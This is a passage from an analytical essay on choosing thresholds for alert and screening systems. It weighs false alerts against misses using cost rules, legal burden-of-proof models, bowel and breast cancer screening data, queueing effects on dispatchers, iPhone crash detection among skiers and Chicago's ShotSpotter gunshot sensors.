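Such a cost can be included without measuring it exactly. American organ organisations offer each donated kidney to patients in order of priority, but some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flags kidneys at risk of being wasted so that staff can consider offering them out of order. A false alert means bypassing patients at the top of the list for a kidney that someone would have accepted anyway. The researchers set the cost of a potentially wasted kidney at 1 and the cost of unfairly bypassing patients at 0.5. Under the cost rule, the system should flag a kidney if the chance that it will be hard to place is at least 0.5/1.5, or one in three.

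Pollack and colleagues chose 0.5 to reflect their priorities and plotted the results for other values. At 0.5, their most accurate model flagged 67% of the better-quality kidneys that were hard to place and 14% of those that weren't. If they had given unfairness no weight, the threshold would have been zero and the system would have flagged every kidney.

Even if each cost is measured accurately, adding them together requires further assumptions. The rule assumes that a gain to one person can offset a loss to another, which some moral theories reject. It also assumes that the thousandth false alert does as much harm as the first, which isn't true if alerts compete for the same ambulances. It treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size. A risk-averse operator might reject that equivalence, but *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms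 with Risk Aversion* shows that risk aversion can raise or lower the best threshold, so it isn't a general argument for more alerts.

### Unreliable probabilities

The rule also assumes that a score of 0.092 means a 9.2% chance of harm. Suppose the operator in the worked example adopts the social threshold, but its software overstates the odds of harm tenfold. A person whose true probability of harm is 0.01 then gets a score of about 0.092, so the system behaves as it did at the private threshold. Third parties would be no better off, even though the operator could honestly report that it had counted the harm to them.

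An error of this size could easily happen if the target is rarer in use than in the training data, as with the HIV software moved from the methadone clinic to blood donors. Elkan gives a correction equivalent to multiplying the reported odds by the real base-rate odds and dividing by the training-data base-rate odds. If half the training cases are harmful and the real base rate is 1%, a reported probability of 0.5 becomes 0.01. The correction works only if the base rate is the only thing that has changed. If harmless people in the new place also look different, for example because more of them carry tools, the operator needs new data.

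The operator can instead search for the threshold with the lowest cost on past cases, without trusting the probabilities. In the scikit-learn example, this produced a threshold of 0.03 instead of the theoretical 0.17. On a separate set of applicants, the bank's cost was 143 with this threshold and 209 with the default of 0.5. But when the programmers searched on the data they had used to train the model, they got 0.25. The documentation attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the threshold suited the quirks of those records. Searching also requires knowing the correct outcomes of past cases, and the London police have no record of the wanted people their cameras missed.

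Designers have to decide what the system should do when it is unsure of the probability itself. Pollack and colleagues' system decides a case only if its whole range of plausible probabilities is on one side of the threshold. In tests it decided 93.5% of kidney cases and left the rest for further review. The system for cyberattack alerts instead escalates uncertain cases even if they are slightly below the threshold. That is reasonable when the company's own analysts do the extra work, but if a street camera used the same rule, the extra alerts would burden passers-by.

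### Different costs for different cases

A single threshold is right only if the costs are the same in every case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 4%.

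Varying the threshold with the size of a payment is easy, but varying it with the person is harder. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) allows the stakes of being classified to differ between groups, as they plainly do if police treat some students more roughly than others. Suppose that in the worked example a false alert costs 4 for half the people and 14 for the other half, which keeps the average at 9. The best thresholds are about 0.048 for the first half and 0.13 for the second. A single threshold of 0.092 gives too little protection to the people whom false alerts hurt most.

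Setting a separate threshold for each group is mathematically simple. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models an institution that does this and can optimise each threshold independently. But a school that required stronger evidence to raise an alert about some students than about others would face objections, including from students who felt less safe as a result. Searching students less roughly would reduce the difference in costs between groups while keeping the same standard of evidence for everyone.

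### When people respond to the threshold

So far the base rate has been fixed at 1%. This is more reasonable for car crashes, whose frequency doesn't depend on a phone's alert threshold, than for searches, fines and reports to the police, which people can try to avoid by changing what they do.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, examines this problem in law, where the threshold is the strength of evidence a court needs to hold someone liable. He starts from the medical case, in which a doctor weighs the benefit of treating the sick against the harm of treating the healthy. A court's threshold also affects how people behave, because they know about it before they act. Lowering it makes punishment more likely, which deters some people from doing harm but also leads some to stop doing harmless things that look suspicious. Kaplow calls the latter effect chilling.

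In his example, a lower threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, which deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from it. If each act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 each time, which is the harm avoided minus the benefit that the person gives up. The expected penalty for a similar-looking harmless act rises from 10 to 12, which deters people who would have gained between 10 and 12, and society loses about 11 each time. If the lower threshold deters 50 harmful acts and 600 harmless ones, the gain is 9,750 and the loss is 6,600, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile. If it deters 1,000 harmless acts instead, the loss is 11,000 and lowering the threshold is not worthwhile.

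None of these figures is the probability that the person in court is guilty. They depend on how many people are close to changing their minds, which is very hard to find out. An alert system's records don't contain this information, because the system raises no alert about a student who has stopped waiting outside after practice. If enough innocent people stay away, the number of false alerts will fall, and the system will seem to do less harm.

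A stricter threshold can increase the number of innocent people punished. Suppose it reduces the chance that an innocent person under scrutiny is found liable from 4% to 3%, but the number of innocent people under scrutiny rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Mistaken findings then rise from 40 to 45. Kaplow describes two ways the number under scrutiny could rise. Where officials watch for suspicious conduct, a stricter threshold discourages fewer innocent people from doing things that look suspicious, so more of them come under scrutiny. Where officials investigate crimes after the event, weaker deterrence leads to more crimes, and so to more investigations and more innocent suspects.

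Kaplow accepts that the ordinary cost rule is right for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug, because what matters there is whether this driver or this drug will do harm. A crash detector involves the same kind of decision. A school gun detector is a mixed case, because it is meant to interrupt an attack but may also persuade a student to leave a gun at home.

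*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the standard of proof in common-law courts may be better suited to deterrence than to minimising errors. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* explains that in earlier legal models that considered deterrence but not chilling, the best threshold maximises the difference between the chance of punishing the guilty and the chance of punishing the innocent. For an alert system, this difference is the hit rate minus the false-alert rate. In the worked example, it is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 at the private threshold and 0.44 − 0.02 = 0.42 at the social one. If being flagged is equally unpleasant for everyone, moving from the private to the social threshold removes more than a third of the incentive not to carry something dangerous.

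That doesn't necessarily make the move a mistake. If the criterion stayed where it was and more people began carrying dangerous things, the total cost would return to 173,000 only when the base rate reached about 2.8%, nearly three times its original level. This rough estimate of how strong the response would have to be leaves out any harm dangerous people do even when the system catches them.

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, show that the operator's goal matters more once people respond. In their model, an operator announces a rule, and each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, at a cost that varies from person to person. The operator then rewards or penalises each person based on an imperfect score, which tends to be higher for people who complied. People comply if their cost is less than the stakes multiplied by the same difference between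 the two rates.

The best rule in this model is always a single threshold, but it may penalise high scores instead of low ones. In one example, 16% of people would comply with no incentive at all. The most accurate ordinary rule, which penalises low scores, classifies 85% of people correctly, and 91% comply. A rule that rewards only the very lowest scores classifies 87% correctly, but only 7% comply. It penalises about 94% of people, including practically everyone who complied. This rule is more accurate because it removes the incentive to comply, and when almost nobody complies, an operator can be right most of the time by penalising nearly everyone. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, found the same reversal in a simpler model, where the reversed rule was 80.1% accurate and the ordinary rule 78.7%.

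No school is likely to announce such a rule. The result is more useful as a warning about judging operators by accuracy, since an operator can be accurate while making conduct worse. Penn and Patty identify conditions that rule out the perverse threshold. The main one is that, whatever the operator decides about someone, it should be at least as happy if that person complied as if they didn't.

The simple cost rule fails this test. It gives a true alert a cost of zero and a false alert a positive cost, so an operator that has flagged someone would prefer the person to be guilty. Penn and Patty prove that failing the test makes the perverse rule optimal in some circumstances, though not necessarily in those of the worked example. The remedy is to count the harm of wrongdoing, whether or not the system catches it, and to ensure that a true alert costs at least as much as a false one. Adding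 the same amount to C_M and C_TA does not change the difference between them, so it does not affect the threshold when conduct is fixed. It matters only when people adjust their conduct in response to the threshold, because the operator then has a reason to prevent wrongdoing as well as to detect it.

People may also respond by disguising what they do. Penn and Patty add an option to cheat, which raises a person's score and costs less than complying. The best rule may then have two cut-offs. In one example, 35% of people cheated under the most accurate single threshold. A rule that penalised only middling scores reduced cheating to 21%, because some people who would have cheated now had a chance of escaping a penalty without doing so. Accuracy was slightly higher and compliance slightly lower.

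## What medical screening teaches about weighing the two errors

Medical screening comes close to the simple case in which an operator only has to weigh false alerts against misses, because a tumour doesn't change its behaviour when a hospital lowers a threshold. Doctors have argued for decades about how to weigh the two errors, with large trials and national registries to draw on.

### Threshold probability and net benefit

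In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat, or order a test first. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. If no test is available, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is at least H / (B + H), which is the cost-minimising rule in medical terms.

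A test creates two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the disease is too unlikely for even a test to be worthwhile. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. The lower of the two is:

testing threshold = (false-alert rate × H + cost of the test) / (hit rate × B + false-alert rate × H)

Suppose B is 9 and H is 1, so the threshold without a test is 10%. A test with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 10% causes the patient 0.05 of harm through discomfort and risk. The doctor should start testing at a 1.8% probability of disease and treat without testing only above 47%. If the test were more accurate or caused less discomfort and risk, the doctor should start testing at an even lower probability.

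Pauker and Kassirer derive thresholds from benefits and harms. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, works in the other direction and infers the relative harms from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. Among men with a risk of exactly 20%, four are healthy for every one with cancer. He therefore accepts four unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, and regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general:

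acceptable false alerts per case found = (1 − threshold probability) / threshold probability

The net benefit of a policy uses this exchange rate to subtract false alerts from cases found. For n people tested:

net benefit = true alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × threshold probability / (1 − threshold probability)

A real example is the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which screens for bowel cancer by measuring traces of blood in stool. Screening programmes offer a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to anyone whose reading reaches the cut-off. In *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026) analysed the tests of 7,398 people in Germany who were all about to have a colonoscopy regardless of their FIT result, so the researchers knew who had a growth.

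The table gives their results per 100,000 people for the lowest and highest cut-offs in use anywhere. Cut-offs are in micrograms of blood protein per gram of stool, and a case is a cancer or an advanced precancerous growth. The last two columns give the net benefit, in cases per 100,000, for someone who would accept nine false alerts per case found (a threshold probability of 10%) and for someone who would accept only two (33%).

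| Policy | Cases found | False alerts | Net benefit, accepting nine | Net benefit, accepting two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examine at 120 or above | 1,658 | 971 | 1,550 | 1,170 |
| Examine at 8.5 or above | 5,419 | 12,170 | 4,070 | −670 |
| Examine everybody | 11,138 | 88,862 | 1,260 | −33,290 |

The low cut-off is best for the first person and worse than no screening at all for the second. It becomes the better of the two cut-offs for someone who would accept more than about three false alerts per case. Someone who would accept more than about 13 would do better to skip the stool test and go straight to colonoscopy. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that decision curve analysis doesn't identify a single best policy when the best one depends on the threshold. The calculation also counts finding a precancerous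 growth as equal to finding a cancer, which makes the low cut-off look better than it is.

### Mammography

Radiologists in different countries have used very different thresholds for the same disease. *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2003) looked at women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram in the late 1990s. Two American programmes recalled 14.4% and 12.5% of them for further tests, and the British programme recalled 7.6%. The American programmes found 5.8 and 5.9 cancers per 1,000 women, and the British one found 6.3.

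If the countries had differed only in their thresholds, the Americans should have found more cancers by recalling more women. They did not, which suggests that the British programme was better at telling cancers from harmless shadows, unless the women screened in the two countries differed. British radiologists each read far more mammograms than their American counterparts.

The British argument has been mostly about overdiagnosis, the discovery of a real cancer that would never have caused trouble. *The Benefits and Harms of Breast Cancer Screening* (2012), an independent panel's review of the trials, estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and leads to 129 overdiagnoses. About three women are therefore treated unnecessarily for each death prevented. The panel stressed how uncertain these figures were, but concluded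 that screening should continue and that women should be told about both the benefit and the harm.

An overdiagnosis is a true alert, because the cancer is there. In the cost rule, its harm counts against true alerts and so reduces the average benefit of finding a case. A programme that counted every cancer found as a success would set its threshold too low. But a stricter threshold might not help much if the harmless cancers look just like the dangerous ones.

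Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported the first results of MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 80,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. In the AI group, software scored each image from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest. Screening with AI found 244 cancers and led to 861 recalls, while standard screening found 203 cancers and led to 817 recalls in a control group of almost the same size. That is 41 more cancers found and 44 more recalls with AI, which also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

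The threshold in this trial determined how much attention radiologists gave each image, but they still decided whom to recall. A mistake by the software at that threshold either took a few extra minutes of a radiologist's time or left an image with one reader instead of two. The trial is therefore good evidence for using AI to direct radiologists' checking, but much weaker evidence for a system that recalls women based only on its own score.

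### The bowel-cancer stool test

The cut-off for the stool test varies more than tenfold between programmes. The table lists some cut-offs in force in 2026. The last two columns come from Ola and colleagues' German participants, so they show what each cut-off would do in a single population.

| Cut-off (µg/g) | Where | People referred | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Flanders | 17.6% | 98% |
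| 15 | Czech Republic, Norway, Israel | 10.8% | 91% |
| 20 | Denmark, Italy, Australia | 8.8% | 89% |
| 30 | France | 6.7% | 85% |
| 40 | New Zealand, women in Sweden | 5.7% | 81% |
| 47 | Netherlands | 5.1% | 80% |
| 80 | Scotland, Wales, parts of England, men in Sweden | 3.7% | 76% |
| 120 | Northern Ireland, the rest of England | 2.6% | 56% |

England is lowering its cut-off from 120 to 80 area by area and should finish by March 2028, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026) puts Lincolnshire in the first wave. A reading of 100 now leads to a referral there, but not in areas that haven't switched. Northern Ireland's cut-off was still 120 in April, as Bowel Cancer UK complained in *Northern Ireland at a standstill*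 (2026).

Sweden's bowel screening programme sets separate thresholds for men and women, which a school would find hard to defend. At the same cut-off, the test misses a larger share of cancers in women than in men, so a lower cut-off for women brings the two miss rates closer together. But Ola and colleagues point out that bowel growths are also less common in women, so the policy widens the gap in precision, and more of the women referred will turn out to have nothing seriously wrong.

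These differences come more from the supply of colonoscopies than from disagreement about how bad a missed cancer is. Whyte, Thomas and colleagues (2022) asked in *Optimizing the Design of a Repeated Fecal Immunochemical Test Bowel Cancer Screening Programme* how England could best use 50,000 screening colonoscopies a year. The 20 most cost-effective plans had cut-offs between 127 and 166. If more colonoscopies became available, the researchers advised inviting younger people before lowering the cut-off.

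In *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, Whyte and Sun (2025) later estimated for the government what lower cut-offs would do. At a cut-off of 120, the programme would examine 78,522 people a year and find 6,292 cancers, or one for every 12 people examined. At 80, it would examine 28,341 more people and find 663 more cancers, or one for every 43 additional people examined. The decision to lower a threshold depends on what the additional examinations would find, and they would find cancer far less often than the programme's average suggests. They would also find 2,017 more high-risk polyps, so about one in 11 would find either cancer or a high-risk polyp.

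Colonoscopies also injure a few people. Whyte and Sun expect cases of bleeding or a perforated bowel to rise from 133 to 182 a year, but they also predict 867 fewer deaths from bowel cancer a year once the programme has run at the lower cut-off for a generation. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) says the change will save £32 million a year. That figure matches Whyte and Sun's estimate of the savings on cancer treatment, which leaves out the cost of the extra colonoscopies.

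The estimate of 663 cancers is uncertain because it rests on a pilot study that found only 73. About 38 of those had readings above 120 and 42 had readings above 80, and both figures are interpolated. By the same method, moving from 80 to 60 would take 76 examinations per extra cancer, and moving from 60 to 40 would take only 13. Each extra cancer should take more examinations to find as the threshold falls, so the drop from 76 to 13 is probably due to chance in a small sample. In the German data, 30 of 54 cancers had readings above 120 and 41 had readings above 80, an increase of 37%, compared with 11% in the pilot. The true benefit of England's change could be several times the official figure.

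England's programme tests almost five million people a year, but only those above the cut-off have a colonoscopy. Nobody can tell from its records how many people below the cut-off had cancer at the time.

The Netherlands moved its cut-off in the other direction. Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020) report in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* that the programme began in 2014 with a cut-off of 15 and raised it to 47 within months, because referrals exceeded the number of colonoscopies hospitals could provide. The change created a rough experiment, since some people in the first round were tested at 15 and others at 47. That round found 43.3 cancers or advanced growths per 1,000 people tested at 15, and 31.5 per 1,000 tested at 47. Two years later everyone was tested at 47, and this second test narrowed the gap in total findings by about 40%, from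 11.8 to 7.0 per 1,000.

A miss does less harm in a screening programme that repeats the test, provided that the disease is slow, because a later round can still catch it in time. Repeating the test two years later would not make up for a gun detector's miss.

Low cut-offs also achieve little if people who test positive don't then have a colonoscopy. In the Czech Republic, where the cut-off is 15, only 58% of people with a positive test had one, and the average wait in late 2025 was 80 days, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*. Denmark, with a cut-off of 20, examines about 90% and schedules them within 14 days.

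### How many false alarms people say they would accept

Screening errors affect the people screened, so researchers can ask them about the trade-off. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) surveyed 479 American women about mammograms. They found that 63% thought 500 or more false alarms per life saved was reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. Among women who had already had a false alarm, 39% would tolerate 10,000, so experiencing that harm hadn't made them less tolerant of it.

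By that standard, the bowel programme is very cautious. Dividing Whyte and Sun's 28,341 extra examinations by the 867 deaths prevented gives about 33 examinations per death. Lowering the cut-off to 20 would raise this to about 60. Both ratios compare early examinations with deaths prevented decades later, and a colonoscopy is much more unpleasant than a second mammogram. Even so, the ratios are so far below 500 that the public's dislike of false alarms can't explain England's high cut-off.

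Answers about overdiagnosis vary even more. Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 1,000 people in Britain, asking how many overdiagnosed cases they would accept per 1,000 people screened in scenarios with different cancers and benefits. The median answers ranged from 113 to 313. Between 4% and 7% of respondents would accept none, and between 7% and 14% would accept the overdiagnosis of everyone screened, though this last group probably had not pictured what they were agreeing to. Because answers vary so much, any single national threshold will conflict with many people's own preferences.

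### How a screening committee decides

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers, who decide whether to offer screening. The committee's criteria require a known distribution of test values, an agreed cut-off and evidence from randomised trials that screening reduces illness or death. If the person screened has no prospect of benefit, the committee won't consider the programme further.

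The UK National Screening Committee's *Note of the meeting held on the 29 June 2018* (2018) records two decisions. The committee advised against screening for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, partly because it worried that the questionnaire for picking out people at risk would produce false alerts. Before deciding on the stool test, it had commissioned a model from the University of Sheffield, questioned the modellers at workshops and held a three-month public consultation, which drew 36 responses. Twelve members attended, including doctors, a health economist and three representatives of patients and the public. They recommended testing people aged 50 to 74 every two years at an adjustable cut-off, aiming for 20 "when capacity allows".

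The committee compares options by quality-adjusted life years, which count the length and quality of life, and by net monetary benefit, which is the monetary value of those years minus the cost. Ministers may prefer a simpler measure, such as the number of cancers found. Whyte and Sun warn that this number does not show whether the cancers were found early, how old the patients were, or whether the cancers needed finding.

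This process is slow. England began lowering its cut-off almost eight years after the committee recommended it, and the new target is still four times the recommended level. But the recommendation, the programme's target and the shortage that explains the difference are all public. Few operators of alert systems publish as much about their thresholds.

### When someone else bears the false alert

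A screening programme can base its threshold on how the people it screens weigh the two errors, because they stand to benefit, can decline and bear both errors themselves. They are making a trade-off about their own lives. Much of this justification no longer holds when false alerts fall on third parties.

The man considering a biopsy compares two things that could happen to him, so his answer of 20% doesn't involve weighing his interests against another person's. A passer-by judging police cameras does have to weigh them, because the wrongful search would happen to him and the attack might happen to someone else. Surveys don't solve this problem. Women who accepted 500 false alarms per life saved were thinking of alarms and lives that might be their own. If people who never expect to be searched accepted 500 searches of strangers per life saved, their answer would show how much they value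 protection but little about the harm of a search.

People may be able to weigh the two errors fairly if they face the risk of both in advance. Suppose everyone in a city has the same chance of being hurt in a car crash, has the same chance of needing an ambulance for another reason, and owns a phone with crash detection. Each resident can then weigh quicker rescue after a crash against a longer wait when false alarms occupy ambulances, and a survey of residents would be a fair guide to the threshold. The survey becomes a worse guide as residents' risks become less equal. For example, people without such a phone would face the delays without getting quicker rescue after a crash.

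Many people use their right to decline screening. Whyte and Sun's figures show that about four in ten of those invited in their fifties don't return the stool test, and that about a quarter of people with a positive result in 2023 didn't attend the follow-up examination. Someone who thinks the cut-off is too low can ignore the letter, and more people would probably do so if a programme raised too many false alarms. Third parties such as Taki Allen can't opt out. Even in medicine, though, the right to decline protects people only from false alerts, not from missed cases. Someone in Northern Ireland with a reading of 100 can't choose the lower Scottish cut-off.

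The requirement that the person screened should stand to benefit is too strict to apply directly to third parties. It would forbid an ambulance service from delaying one caller to reach another. Students might meet the requirement because a gun detector could protect them. The volunteer who checks a bogus bug report might meet it if the same system also finds real bugs in his software, but the caller delayed by someone else's phone wouldn't. When a third party gets nothing in return, the operator must justify the burden by something other than the third party's supposed consent.

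Bowel screening also affects third parties, because patients with symptoms need the same colonoscopies as people with positive stool tests. Even at a cut-off of 20, most bowel cancers would still be found outside screening. Whyte and Sun therefore recommend comparing how often colonoscopy finds cancer in each group before deciding where to use additional capacity. If 43 more colonoscopies would find one cancer among people newly referred under a lower cut-off but several among patients with symptoms, lowering the cut-off could harm people who never took the test. A planner can count that harm without asking anyone's consent because it is measured in the same unit as the benefit.

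The threshold probability is still useful when consent is missing, because it expresses a technical setting as a trade-off that outsiders can dispute. In the earlier example of scanning 100,000 people, the private threshold of 0.01 allows 99 false alerts for one more dangerous person caught, and the social threshold allows about ten. A school board may have no opinion about a score of 0.01, but its members and the students can argue about whether 99 false alerts are too many. Net benefit can also include third parties, if the exchange rate reflects everyone's losses from a false alert.

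The operator also needs to know what would happen at a different threshold, and the stool test shows how hard that is to learn from alerts alone. Someone has to check cases below the current threshold. A school could have reviewers look through a random sample of stored images that raised no alert, without disturbing anyone. But police can't search a random sample of passers-by without imposing the harm they are trying to measure.

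## When false alerts use up shared attention

Alert systems can use up responders' time, much as bowel screening uses up colonoscopy appointments that patients with symptoms need. An alert can take up responders' time without accusing anyone, as when a skier's fall triggers a phone's car-crash alert.

False alerts do two kinds of harm. Crowding is the delay to other people while responders deal with an alert, and it ends when the backlog clears. Dilution is the loss of trust in later alerts, among responders or the public, as people learn that many of them are false. It builds up slowly and can outlast the alerts that caused it. Banks' reports of suspicious payments, burglar alarms and AI-written bug reports can also cause both.

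### Why each extra alert costs more than the last

Suppose one dispatcher takes emergency calls in the order they arrive. She can handle 10 an hour on average, so a typical call takes six minutes, and 8 an hour come in at random. She has spare time overall, but sometimes several calls come in together or one takes unusually long, and a queue forms. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes that the lengths of calls follow an exponential distribution, the average time from a call's arrival to its completion is:

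mean time to completion, in hours = 1 / (calls she can handle per hour − calls arriving per hour)

With 8 calls an hour, the mean time is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. One false alert an hour raises arrivals to 9 an hour and the mean time to 1/(10 − 9) hours, or 60 minutes. The false alert takes six minutes of the dispatcher's time, but each of the eight genuine callers waits an average of 30 minutes longer, which adds up to four hours of extra waiting.

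| False alerts per hour | Mean time to completion | Extra waiting for genuine callers, per hour | Extra waiting per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | none | – |
| 0.5 | 40 minutes | 1 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min |
| 1 | 1 hour | 4 h | 4 h |
| 1.5 | 2 hours | 12 h | 8 h |
| 1.75 | 4 hours | 28 h | 16 h |

At two false alerts an hour, the queue would grow without limit.

The last column gives averages, but the next alert always adds more waiting than the average. At one false alert an hour, the average is four hours of waiting per alert, but a small increase in false alerts adds eight hours for each extra one. An operator thinking of lowering its threshold should use the figure for the additional alerts, as with England's extra colonoscopies. It also needs to know how many alerts everyone else is sending. If three companies' devices each send the dispatcher one false alert every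 two hours, the third company's devices double the mean time from one hour to two, even though they are no worse than the others. None of the three companies could discover this by testing its own product.

The delay from false alerts also depends on spare capacity. Two dispatchers sharing one queue would complete calls in about seven minutes on average, and an extra false alert every hour would add only about 23 seconds to that average. The lone dispatcher could also cut her average handling time from six minutes to just under five and a half, which would let her handle one false alert an hour and still complete calls in 30 minutes on average.

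Another option is to give human callers priority. If the dispatcher set aside an automated alert whenever a person called, the mean time for callers would return to 30 minutes, however many alerts came in. But with one alert an hour, the alerts would take five hours on average, which is too long to help someone lying unconscious in a car.

### Crash detection on the ski slopes

Dispatchers in Colorado faced this problem in the winter of 2022–23. When Apple's new iPhone 14 detected a jolt like that of a severe car crash, it sounded an alarm, then called emergency services unless its owner cancelled within 20 seconds. Skiers with phones deep in their pockets often didn't notice the alarm. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that in one December weekend, Summit County's dispatchers took 71 automated calls from phones and watches at four ski areas, none of which involved an emergency.

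The dispatchers rang each phone back. If nobody answered, ski patrollers checked the location. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, said that her staff were "absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it". Eastman reports in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* that her centre received 111 automated crash calls in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. January's calls averaged about 17 a day, for a team of two call-takers.

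Other counties handled the automated calls differently. In Pitkin County, the one or two operators on duty could put an existing emergency call on hold to answer one. Grand County's dispatchers often screened the calls and didn't ring back without some other sign of trouble. The county's sheriff said the calls were time-consuming but hadn't affected dispatch. These accounts are officials' impressions and don't measure how long other callers waited. Dispatchers also couldn't safely ignore the calls. In Vail, two iPhones called the emergency line at the same moment because both owners were in a real car crash.

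Apple wrote in its manual that the feature would detect "as many severe crashes as possible, while minimizing false positives", but no threshold can do both. Apple had developed the detector using crash laboratories, real crashes and a lot of driving, whereas on a ski slope sudden stops are common and cars are rare. Using the detector there repeats the mistake of moving HIV software from a methadone clinic to blood donors. The phone already sends its coordinates with each call, so in principle it could require stronger evidence on a ski run and still miss almost no car crashes, though it might fail to report a few badly injured skiers.

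In the autumn of 2022, Apple told Summit County's sheriff that it had completed an update that would reduce the calls, but he saw no change. The rising monthly counts don't prove that the update failed, because the ski season was also getting busier. Apple told Pitkin County that it hoped to release a fix in the first quarter of 2023, and a company representative visited Dummer's centre to watch the calls come in. The counts stop in January, too early to tell whether that fix worked. Owners could also switch the feature off, which might help a stranger's call get through sooner, but the owners would lose its protection.

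### Gunshot detection in Chicago

Researchers have measured crowding more directly in Chicago. Between January 2017 and May 2018, the city's police introduced ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector, in 12 of their 22 districts. Microphones on buildings and lamp posts pick up bangs, software classifies and locates them, and a reviewer at the company checks each one before passing it to the police. The police give these alerts the same priority as emergency calls about an imminent threat to life. Officers must search within 25 metres of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence.

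Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (*Journal of Human Resources*), used the staggered rollout of the sensors to estimate their effect on 911 callers. Districts got the sensors at different times, and ten never got them. The researchers compared the change in response times in districts that had just got sensors with the change over the same period in districts without them. This removes lasting differences between districts and anything that affected the whole city equally. The method assumes that response times would have moved in parallel without the sensors, and the researchers found little sign of diverging trends in the year before installation.

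Topper and Ferrazares's 2024 draft reports about 70 alerts a day, taking up roughly 75 hours of officers' time. For the most urgent 911 calls, dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to find a free officer, and officers arrived almost two minutes (13%) later. The chance that a call ended in an arrest fell by 9%. Since only about 3% of these calls had led to an arrest, that is roughly one fewer arrest for every 370 calls. The drop came from calls unrelated to guns.

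The delays were longer when officers were scarce, as expected if crowding caused them. Dispatch slowed by 27% on days when a district had fewer officer-hours than usual and by 14% on better-staffed days. Each additional alert in a day was associated with officers arriving eight seconds later at the average urgent call. A district handles about 73 such calls a day, so one alert added nearly ten minutes to other callers' combined waiting time.

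However, districts with sensors had about six alerts a day. At eight seconds each, these would delay arrivals by 48 seconds, about half of the overall estimate. Either the delay isn't proportional to the number of alerts, or something else that changed around the same time also slowed the police. Topper and Ferrazares checked two other possible causes, new police technology centres and body cameras, and neither explained the result. Their arrival figures are also less reliable than their dispatch figures, because arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls.

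The study measures the effect of all alerts, not only false ones. ShotSpotter's maker claimed 97% accuracy for 2019 to 2021, but according to the draft nobody had independently tested that. Whether an alert is true makes little difference to crowding, because an officer who spends 20 minutes looking for a real gunman is just as unavailable to other callers as one who spends 20 minutes looking for a firework. If true alerts harmed third parties as much as false ones, the social threshold in the earlier example of scanning 100,000 people would rise slightly, from 0.092 to 0.1.

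The sensors also help police reach gunfire sooner. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, by the chief executive of SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, cites research in Kansas City in which alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call. A summary from the National Institute of Justice also reports faster responses to gunfire, but no fall in the number of gunshot victims and no rise in the share of crimes solved. Police in Kansas City were also 15% more likely to class an alert as "unfounded" than a 911 call. An unfounded alert isn't necessarily false, since a gunman may leave no evidence behind.

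We can roughly compare the time gained and lost. If each of Chicago's 70 daily alerts brought police 93 seconds sooner, the total gain would be just under two hours a day. If the 12 districts with sensors each handled 73 urgent calls a day and officers reached each one 100 seconds later, the total daily loss would be about 24 hours.

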